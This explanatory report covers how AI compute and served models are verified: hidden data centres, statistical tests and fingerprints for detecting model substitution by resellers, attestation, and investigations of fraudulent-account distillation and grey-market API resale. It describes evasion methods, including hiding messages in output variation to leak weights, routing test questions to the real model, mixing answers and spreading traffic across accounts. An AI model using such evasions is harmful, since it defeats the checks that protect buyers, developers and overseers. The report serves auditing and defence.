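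Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues call their proposal conceptual and report only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical line at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They argue that the parts are already on sale and that a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the hard drives needed to store a year of output from 100,000 GPUs would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size.

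The largest remaining gap is that the operator can hide a message in the model's answers. Because of rounding differences, running a model again doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate slight variations, which can carry the message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable would largely close the gap, and some developers already use it.

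### Compute that nobody declares

A supplier on a marketplace usually wants to overstate how many chips it has, while a developer trying to stay below a legal threshold wants to understate it. Signatures and timed tests are much less useful against understatement, because a developer that passes a test for 1,000 chips may be running another 500 elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into two parts. A verifier must account for all the work done in the data centres it knows about and establish that there are no large hidden ones.

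For a known data centre, the verifier can compare the compute used by the jobs it has checked with the total capacity, as in an audit of a cloud provider. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one reason the two may not match: chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier allows every operator that margin, one that doesn't repeat calculations can hide an undeclared 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

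Timed tests can help with the remaining capacity. If the verifier keeps every idle chip busy with puzzles, the operator can't use those chips for anything else. But at the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, running puzzles on 10,000 otherwise idle chips would waste about 336 megawatt-hours of electricity a day.

A tamper-proof counter in each chip would be more efficient. One design that Ansari describes would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Existing chips have counters for debugging, but software can access them, so a determined operator might falsify the readings. Ansari cites estimates that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate processor that would issue receipts for what data a chip had processed and how. It acknowledges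 the unsolved problem that an operator might smuggle in the results of undeclared computing disguised as training data.

None of these methods can find a chip that never answers a challenge. A hidden data centre has no landmark timing its responses and no recorder on its cables, and if its chips were smuggled, the official registry may list them somewhere else. The verifier has to look for other evidence. Heat and electricity use can reveal a large site, and the chip maker's sales records may show that thousands of chips are unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. These measures need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

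An ordinary cloud customer presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it can prove what it rents from one provider but not that it rents nothing from another and owns no chips. Baker and colleagues limit their aim to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A customer with 300 undeclared chips would need only about 420 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings could supply.

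## Controlled tests of which model a reseller serves

A reseller can charge for an expensive model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, send the requests to a cheaper one, and keep the difference. Buyers have little evidence of which model they are getting except its answers.

A reseller that lists GPT-5 claims that its service supplies the model and that it has permission to sell it. Tests of the answers can check only the first claim. An unauthorised reseller that forwards every request unchanged to the developer's own API would pass any such test, because the developer's model generates the answers. An authorised host can fail if it alters the model to save money. A buyer has to ask the developer whether a reseller has permission.

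### Comparing two sets of answers

AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. A tester therefore compares how often each answer appears. Suppose the official service answers "A" 70% of the time and the suspect service 50%. With 100 answers from each, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of chance variation) is

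√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.068

The gap of 0.20 is about 2.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large only about three times in 1,000. With ten answers from each, the standard error is about 0.21, so the same gap is about 0.9 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about 35% of the time, so the tester learns almost nothing.

Testers often flag a service if a difference as large as the one they measured would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With this threshold, they wrongly flag about one in 20 honest services.

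*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that checks whether a service is running the claimed model by asking it to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models have characteristic preferences even when told to choose at random. The test collects 50 answers to each of five such questions from the suspect service and compares them with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. The researchers tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four models whose costs they studied, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. With only ten answers per question, accuracy for one of the four, GLM-5.3, fell to about 91.5%.

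### Model Equality Testing

Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so counting identical ones doesn't work. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead measure how far apart two sets of answers to the same prompts are. Their measure is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = average similarity within the official set + average similarity within the suspect set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

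The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). If both sets came from the same model, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. In the earlier example, two official answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two suspect answers match with probability 0.50, and an official and a suspect answer also match with probability 0.50. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

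To test whether chance could explain a distance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the original, the tester flags the service.

Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The alternatives included models that put a hidden statistical watermark in their text and quantised models, which are compressed by storing their weights (the numbers learned in training) with fewer bits. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

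"Model Equality Testing" reports on tests in summer 2024 of 31 endpoints, each serving one Llama model at one of nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged every endpoint at Perplexity, whose version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Meta publishes the Llama weights for others to host, so the result is evidence of altered models, not of unauthorised resale.

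Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output. One was Together AI, which passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, had co-founded the company. The researchers disclose this connection in the paper and say they didn't share the results with Together AI before publication.

### Fingerprints

Model Equality Testing can show that two services differ, but not which model the suspect service is using. Asking the model its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, and that an Alibaba model said it was from Google's DeepMind. A reseller can also add a hidden instruction telling the model that it is a different one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), three other companies' models identified themselves correctly much less often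 when told that they were Meta's Llama.

Pasquini and colleagues developed LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to about eight indirect questions. They chose questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers consistently, even when an application gives it special instructions or increases the randomness of its output. For example, models asked about the size of their training data often give made-up answers that differ from model to model. LLMmap turns the questions and answers into a fingerprint, a list of numbers, and compares it with a library of known models. It correctly identified which of 42 versions it was testing more than 95% of the time.

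LLMmap can only name models in its library, so it may match an unfamiliar model to the nearest known one. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that in a later test on modified versions of known models, LLMmap ranked the correct parent model first in only 5 of 22 cases.

### An audit of unauthorised resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used both methods on unauthorised resellers. To find them, the researchers began with papers from two 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and one on language technology. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used commercial model APIs, and 21 of those sent requests to an unauthorised reseller's address. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, looked in those projects for more resellers, and repeated this until they found no new ones.

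The researchers found 17 services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of these papers. By December 2025, papers connected with the most popular service had more than 5,900 citations. An address in published code gives readers good reason to ask whether the results came through that service, but doesn't prove that they did. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

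This search was likely to find services popular with researchers and miss those that sell mainly to businesses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 17 services may not represent the whole market.

The researchers tested three of the services in depth, labelled A, E and H in the paper, which they chose for their popularity, public access and range of models. Between September and December 2025, they requested eight models from each service: three from OpenAI, three Gemini models from Google and two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They compared all eight with the official services on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and three of the eight on medical and legal questions. They ran each test three times and averaged the results.

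| Result | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints matched to a different model, out of 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Matched to the right model, but at an unusually large distance | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model Equality Tests that found a difference, out of 22 | 19 | 7 | 14 |
| Average accuracy loss in mathematics and science (percentage points) | 9.8 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Average accuracy loss in medicine and law (percentage points) | 17.0 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
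| The same, without Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 46%, to a model other than the advertised one. To check for false alarms, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. If those rates held in the market, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably not false alarms. However, the trial may understate LLMmap's error rates because the researchers modelled the substitutes on patterns they had already found.

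Model Equality Testing found differences in 40 of 66 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about three. Service A did worst on both methods and Service E did best, so a buyer's risk depended heavily on the reseller.

The evidence about which models the resellers used is weaker. At A and E, LLMmap matched the model sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But the match was poor, and accuracy on the mathematics exam fell by only 2 to 8 points. A small model should have done far worse, since Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3% on the same exam. Either LLMmap misidentified the substitute, or these services used a stronger model for the exam questions than for the fingerprint questions.

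Four of the 11 mismatches point to a more expensive model than the advertised one. For example, H's GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5, which costs five times as much at OpenAI's prices. A reseller would be unlikely to make that swap to save money, so an LLMmap error or a routing mistake is more likely.

The evidence that a reseller served a cheap substitute is stronger where the methods agree. When a buyer asked H for GPT-4o-mini, the fingerprint pointed to Qwen2.5-7B, Model Equality Testing found a difference on both exams, and accuracy in mathematics fell sharply. The two models score almost the same on the science exam, 44.6% and 42.9%, so a buyer who tried only science questions might not have noticed a substitution.

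### Lost accuracy and distorted research

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest losses in medicine and law. It answered 83.8% of the medical questions correctly through Google and about 37% through each reseller. On the legal questions it lost between 40 and 43 points. The paper's counts of individual answers and the last row of the table show that the other two models lost little on average. GPT-5-mini showed no loss on these exams when bought from H.

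LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model but, to save money, switched off or reduced its "thinking" (the reasoning it does before answering). Running the official model without thinking would test this explanation. The scores were nearly identical at three separately operated services, which suggests a common cause, perhaps the same supplier or the same default setting.

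The audit also measured how harmful the models' answers were when researchers used known tricks to get around their safety training. Another model scored the answers, with higher scores meaning more harm. With one trick, official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Another trick raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.02 to 0.04 at A, but both scores are so low that the difference hardly matters.

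A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model, since a weakened model may also be worse at answering harmful requests. Errors in either direction are a problem for safety researchers. For example, a study that accesses Gemini through a reseller could report that it resists an attack that works well on the version Google sells.

Other researchers may then build on the mistake. Zhang and colleagues estimate that repeating the experiments in 30% of the 187 papers, a share assumed for illustration, would directly cost $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. The estimate leaves out later work that relied on wrong results.

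They advise using official access where possible and otherwise treating a reseller as an unverified instrument. Researchers should record the address, model version and date, test the service before and during the experiment, and publish the raw responses. These records wouldn't prevent substitution, but another team could use them to look for it later.

Zhang and colleagues don't extend their audit's results to the 14 services they did not test in depth, and they had no access to any reseller's systems. The tests covered only a few months, and a reseller can change its supplier overnight.

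### Different causes of a failed test

A failed test may mean that the reseller deliberately substituted another model, but a compressed version of the same model, changed settings or an update can also cause the test to fail.

Compression is often hard to detect from a model's text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original models from versions compressed to eight bits, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. Exam scores were of little help either. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test before compression and 77.8% after it.

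Studies disagree about how well Model Equality Testing detects compression. Gao and colleagues reported a median power of 77.4% across tests that included compressed models. Cai and colleagues found that, for smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the rate at which it flags an honest service. The test's usefulness evidently depends on the model and the kind of compression. A buyer may reasonably accept a compressed model that works almost as well if the seller discloses the change and the price reflects it.

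Different settings can change a model's output considerably even when the weights are the same. A reseller might add its own instructions, limit the length of answers or adjust how randomly the model chooses words. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes could make the correct model fail their test, though the effect varied from model to model. The distinction between a changed setting and a substituted model can also be unclear. At A and H, DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved like its non-reasoning counterpart, which may mean only that someone turned off the reasoning, though the buyer still didn't get the advertised product.

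The developer may also have changed the official model since the tester collected the reference answers. A tester can reduce this risk by querying both services during the same hours. Gao and colleagues also suggest running the same test on old and new answers from a single API to check whether it has changed. The tester can keep a copy of an open model's original weights, but the only reference for a closed model is the official API, which may change without notice.

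A test that requires identical answers would reject honest services, because small rounding differences between machines can change an answer. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial APIs with the randomness turned off, and none of the answers exactly matched the ones they got by running the same model on their own machines.

None of these tests can establish intent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes alongside misrepresentation. Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when a service sold as one model matches the fingerprint of another, but they state that this does not show what the operator intended. The reseller's routing records or internal messages would be much better evidence of intent.

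### Why a pass is not proof

A service can pass because the test is too weak. Model Equality Testing missed almost 19% of the known substitutes in the audit's trial.

A dishonest reseller can also mix real and substitute answers. If it sends only one request in five to the cheap model in the earlier example, "A" appears 66% of the time instead of 50%, and the gap from the official service shrinks from 20 points to four. The tester then needs about 2,300 answers from each service, instead of 100, to reach 2.9 standard errors. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of its compressed version, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture no more often than expected by chance.

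A reseller that recognises test questions can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Published exam questions are easy to recognise, and so is the same short question sent 50 times in a row. *KBF*, a method from May 2026, uses replaceable questions near the edge of what a model knows, where models differ in what they can recall. *KBF* (2026) reports that it caught all 155 substitutions tested and wrongly rejected none of 16 honest services, at a cost of about $0.67 per audit for GPT-6 Astra. That sample of honest services is so small that a method that wrongly rejects 10% of them would still have about a 19% chance of passing all 16.

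Another problem is that one model can imitate another's fingerprint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites research in which a weaker model learned through further training to produce the fingerprint of a stronger one.

A pass also applies only to the time of the test. If a reseller uses a substitute on one day in five, a test on a random day has at most a 20% chance of catching it, while tests on ten random days have up to an 89% chance. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) reports a two-round audit of 20 resellers. Some accuracy differences recurred and others changed between rounds, but the audit could not determine their causes.

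That audit also found problems that a model test would miss. Some services returned requests to run software tools that the user had explicitly ruled out. One service's bill included extra input tokens that the auditors could not explain, so a buyer may be overcharged even when the service supplies the right model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes how to check a bill by counting the tokens independently, multiplying by the published prices, and allowing for any discount on text the service has already processed.

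### Attesting the served model

Attestation could replace much of this guesswork, but only if the signed record covers the model's weights as well as the GPU, since the same GPU can run different models.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a way to check which model a machine loads. The software that the hardware measures contains a hash of each model file. When the machine starts, it checks the downloaded weights against these hashes and loads the model only if they match. Compressing or retraining a model changes its weights and therefore their hashes, so the altered model fails the check no matter how similar its answers are to the original's.

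Buyers can calculate the correct digest for an open model themselves, but not for one whose weights are secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes having an open-source server calculate the digest of the secret weights and include it in the signed evidence. A separate certificate would link that digest to a known property, such as a score on a safety test. Proving that the weights belong to a particular commercial model would require its developer to publish or certify the digest.

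The protected mode that attestation requires appears to slow a model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without this mode. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected machine produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. With one request at a time, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second and took 9% longer to begin. The 3% figure is the most relevant to a busy service, though a large model spread over many GPUs might slow down more.

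Getting companies to cooperate is harder. The host needs suitable hardware and server software that outsiders can inspect, and someone has to distribute trustworthy digests. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the attested machine. Otherwise, a host could show auditors a compliant machine and send customers' requests to another.

A reseller of a closed model usually doesn't have the weights, so it can attest only to the software that forwards requests. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a forwarding service that gives the buyer a signed record of the route to the model provider. In a live trial, the service handled 30 requests under the name GPT-5.5, and checking the attestation and opening a secure connection typically took less than ten milliseconds. The record can show that a request reached the provider, but the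 buyer still relies on the provider to run the named model.

An unauthorised reseller could produce the same record using an account it had no right to share. To prove it has permission, a reseller would also need a statement signed by the developer that names the reseller and the models it may sell.

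## Developers' reports and outside investigations of false accounts and resale

Testing a model's answers can't expose an unauthorised reseller that passes every request to the real model. Most of the evidence about these resellers comes from developers, who can see the accounts but often can't tell who controls them, and from journalists and security researchers, who can question sellers but can't see the developers' records.

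### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using false accounts to copy its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

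Distillation is a standard technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that some, including OpenAI, offer customers tools for it. Anthropic objected that the three companies had no permission and had hidden who they were. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company that wants to distill Claude has to make false claims about its identity or location as well as its purpose.

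Anthropic says the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts, both on its own API and on cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies using IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

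Many customers try a new model on the day it comes out, so the quick switch is weak evidence on its own. The matches with named staff are much stronger evidence if they are correct, though they wouldn't show whether the company's management had approved the work. Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so readers can't check the matches.

### Accounts that look ordinary on their own

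The 16 million exchanges average about 667 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a programmer using an AI coding assistant might reach in a few weeks. Some networks send even fewer requests through each account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case in which Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day.

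Reading individual prompts doesn't help much either. In one example Anthropic published, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business might ask for. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Suppose one honest account in 100 uses a prompt like this in a given month. A reviewer who finds it in a single account has no good reason to ban that account. But if 300 accounts share a few payment cards and 250 of them use the prompt, coincidence is implausible, because only about three of 300 unrelated honest accounts would use it. The reviewer can find this pattern only by comparing accounts.

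The comparison shows that the accounts are connected, but not that anyone is doing anything wrong. A company that opens accounts for 300 employees, pays with one card and gives everyone the same template would produce a similar pattern. The developer still has to find out who is using the accounts and why.

Reviewing accounts one at a time works better when a network sends many exchanges in a short time. At the peak of a campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts carried nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 860 per account. A simple volume limit could flag many of those accounts. The network could respond by adding accounts and sending less through each, so the limit would raise its costs without necessarily stopping it.

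### Accusations after February

In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude*. In September, Anthropic published a much larger total for Alibaba and figures for four other companies.

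| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

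The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges in those 14 days as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Its activity may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it.

The two totals of exchanges for Alibaba are compatible. If the total in the June letter covered everything up to 5 June, at least 122 million exchanges must have followed by the end of July, or 2.2 million a day or somewhat more. That is below the peak of nearly 3 million. The account numbers are harder to reconcile, because the total in the letter was 25,000, while in September Anthropic described one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second of unstated size.

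Anthropic also found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This supports its view that rival companies use the same resellers. It also makes the requests harder to attribute, because identifying one user of an account doesn't establish who sent the other requests.

Anthropic says that two of the companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, sent their own customers' requests to Claude. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model or a DeepSeek model received Claude's answers, and the companies kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of the requests contained confidential documents and working passwords. If Anthropic is right, the companies concealed their identity from Anthropic and the real model from their customers.

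Other American developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. These reports make it less likely that Anthropic misread ordinary traffic, but all three developers compete with the companies they accuse.

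The US government has backed the developers. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy warned federal agencies about the practice in a memorandum of 23 April. He mentioned tens of thousands of proxy accounts. That is close to the number Anthropic had published two months earlier, and may come from the same evidence. He promised that the government would help companies build defences and would hold foreign actors accountable. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that this would worry China's AI companies much.

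On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the agencies claim that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's report, published two days later, names five of the six and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

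The advisory may partly repeat what developers told the agencies, since Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities. The agencies could also have evidence of their own, such as intercepted communications, but readers can't treat the advisory as fully independent confirmation without knowing where the information came from.

### Replies and missing evidence

Beijing has called the accusations "baseless", according to AI CERTs. A flat denial gives outsiders no more to examine than an accusation without records.

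Critics outside the Chinese government have mostly questioned Anthropic's motives and consistency. AI developers train their models on copyrighted books and articles, often without permission, so some critics called it hypocritical to object when others train on a model's answers. Fortune (2026) brought up Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that others thought Anthropic wanted to protect its lead by encouraging tighter regulation of Chinese firms. Anthropic does use its findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

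These criticisms are a reason to want independent evidence, but they don't address whether the accounts were false. An independent auditor could settle much of that question by examining a sample of accounts, including the payment records and the data that Anthropic matched to named employees. No outsider has published such a check. Anthropic's customers might reasonably object to giving an auditor their prompts, but the auditor could start with the account records alone.

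The effect on the Chinese companies' models is even less certain. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brings large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This suggests the campaigns could have produced large gains, but it doesn't show how much of a particular model's ability came from Claude. The companies also do their own research and have other training data.

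Evidence might also come from the models themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Washington’s anti-China tech strategy is built on a dangerous illusion* relays Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the US was finding American "watermarks" deep inside Chinese models. If officials published the method, outsiders could test it on Chinese models with public weights. A positive result would not show how a company got the text, since it could have collected Claude's answers from public web pages or bought them from someone else.

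### Who does what in the resale market

The most detailed public account of the resellers comes from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who investigated them for the publication ChinaTalk in May 2026. Qian relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and some of the claims lack independent verification. *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, a Tom's Hardware article summarising the findings, reports that most participants handle only one or two steps of the business.

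Some participants open accounts in bulk. Others supply phone numbers or identity documents, trade unused quotas, or process payments. A reseller buys access to the accounts and runs the server that forwards customers' requests to the developer. The customer deals only with the reseller, and the people who opened the accounts may never learn who uses them.

Francis Cheng, a Hong Kong journalist, interviewed people at the beginning of this chain (Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*). A 24-year-old Indonesian woman earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, for opening an account and buying a subscription with an email address and payment card that strangers had given her. A student earned 20,000 rupiah each time someone she had recruited finished a job, and the recruit got 30,000. The student estimated that she had recruited about 20 people. Cheng also matched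 sellers' videos and photographs to places in Java and Sumatra, which supports the sellers' claim that they travelled there to find recruits.

Account openers like these create a problem similar to one banks have with company directors. The person named on the account exists, lives in a country where Anthropic sells Claude, and may pass an identity check honestly, but the claim that this person will use the account is false.

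Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) report in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* that resellers make little effort to hide. They look for customers on Telegram, GitHub and the shopping site Taobao, and customers can pay in yuan with Alipay or WeChat. The requests then go to the developer through accounts that someone has opened in another country. The article describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants do this work.

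That detail comes from The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which attributes it to one occupant of the building, who put the number at six of roughly 30 tenants. The Korean columnist 안 (2026) also retold it in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*. Three publications therefore carry the story, but only one person is known to have counted the tenants. The story shows that the business can operate openly in one place, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common the business is elsewhere.

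A similar market has grown up in Russia. UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the number of unofficial sellers rose from almost none at the end of 2025 to about 50 by August 2026. GPTunneL, a Russian company that resells access to AI models, estimated their turnover at 100 to 150 million rubles a month, compared with about 700 million for legal sellers. Unofficial sellers would then have 12% to 18% of the combined market. GPTunneL competes with these sellers, and neither its method nor their financial accounts are public.

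### Selling at a tenth of the price

Investigators in several places found similar discounts. Qian reported discounts of up to 90% on the official price of Claude access. A source at a Russian cloud company said some Chinese intermediaries also offer 90% off, while Russian sellers' discounts reached 70%. Okta, which sells login-management software, found discounts of 70% to 90% on underground forums and messaging platforms.

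Okta's researchers looked at individual sellers. One, Poison Claude, openly said that it buys accounts with free cloud credit, pools them, and charges customers 5% to 15% of the official price. At the time, Amazon gave new cloud customers $100 in credit and another $100 for completing certain activities.

These figures allow an estimate of the most a reseller can afford to pay for an account. At 10% of the official price, $100 of credit brings in $10. If the account costs $3, the reseller keeps $7 before other expenses. An account that costs more than $10 is worth buying only if it carries more credit or keeps working after the credit runs out. A check that added $20 to the cost of opening an account could therefore make this kind of resale unprofitable, even if whoever opens the accounts could pass it every time.

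Resellers can spend much more on obtaining larger credits and still make a profit. Google offers some AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credit, which would bring in $35,000 if resold at a tenth of the official price. A reseller could then afford to set up a company and prepare a convincing application. Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened checks on start-ups, educational accounts and security researchers, because people creating fraudulent accounts exploited these programmes most often.

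Okta suspected that a second seller, Ecomagent, used start-up credits. Ecomagent's explanation of its prices mentioned such credits, and a sample answer on its website carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud. But none of the answers to Okta's test requests carried that identifier. Ecomagent may have changed its supplier or copied the sample from elsewhere.

Resellers have other ways of lowering their costs. Some share a $200 monthly subscription among dozens of people. With 40 users, the reseller would pay $5 a month for each. Others use stolen payment cards or API keys that customers have accidentally made public. A reseller can also quietly supply a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

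Free trials also attract cruder fraud. Okta examined sign-ups at an AI video company and found over 105,000 automated attempts from 251 IP addresses, or about 420 per address. A company can block this much more easily than a network that spreads its accounts over thousands of household connections.

Both sellers Okta examined were small, with fewer than 1,000 users each, according to counts they had left exposed on their servers. Poison Claude's count showed 881 users, 872 of them "active". Few online services have 99% of their users active at once, so "active" may mean only that the seller hadn't closed the account. Okta thinks the Chinese-language sellers are much larger.

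### Stored prompts as a second product

A reseller can read and keep everything that passes through its server. When a customer uses an AI coding assistant, this includes the customer's code, the model's attempts to change it, and the customer's corrections. AI companies can train models on these records. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and that their real business is selling the records.

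Anthropic reports evidence that the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' exchanges. A company that obtains Claude's answers this way doesn't need false accounts of its own. Stricter checks on customers' identities would affect it only indirectly, by reducing the number of people who use resellers.

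These sales are unlikely to pay for the whole discount. A reseller that bought access at full price and resold it at 10% of that price would lose 90 cents on every dollar of usage. To break even, it would have to sell the records for 90% of what the answers originally cost. A single buyer might not pay that much, though five buyers paying 18% each would cover it. Cheap accounts probably explain most of the low price, and the records provide extra income.

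Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose its owner. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax or other Chinese developers. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect training data. The missing Chinese models only weakly support this conclusion, because customers in China can buy those models directly and have little need for a reseller. Evidence of what happened to the stored conversations would be more convincing.

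### What people gain by not asking

Each participant in this market has something to lose by finding out more about the others.

| Participant | What it gains | What asking could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Person who opens an account | About $1 to $2 per account | The job |
| Recruiter | About $1 per completed account | Recruits and future work |
| Reseller | A profit on cheap accounts, and possibly income from stored prompts | Customers who value anonymity |
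| Customer | A discount of 70% to 90%, or access where the developer doesn't sell | The discount or the access |
| Company that buys stored conversations | Training data without accounts of its own | The ability to say it didn't know where the data came from |
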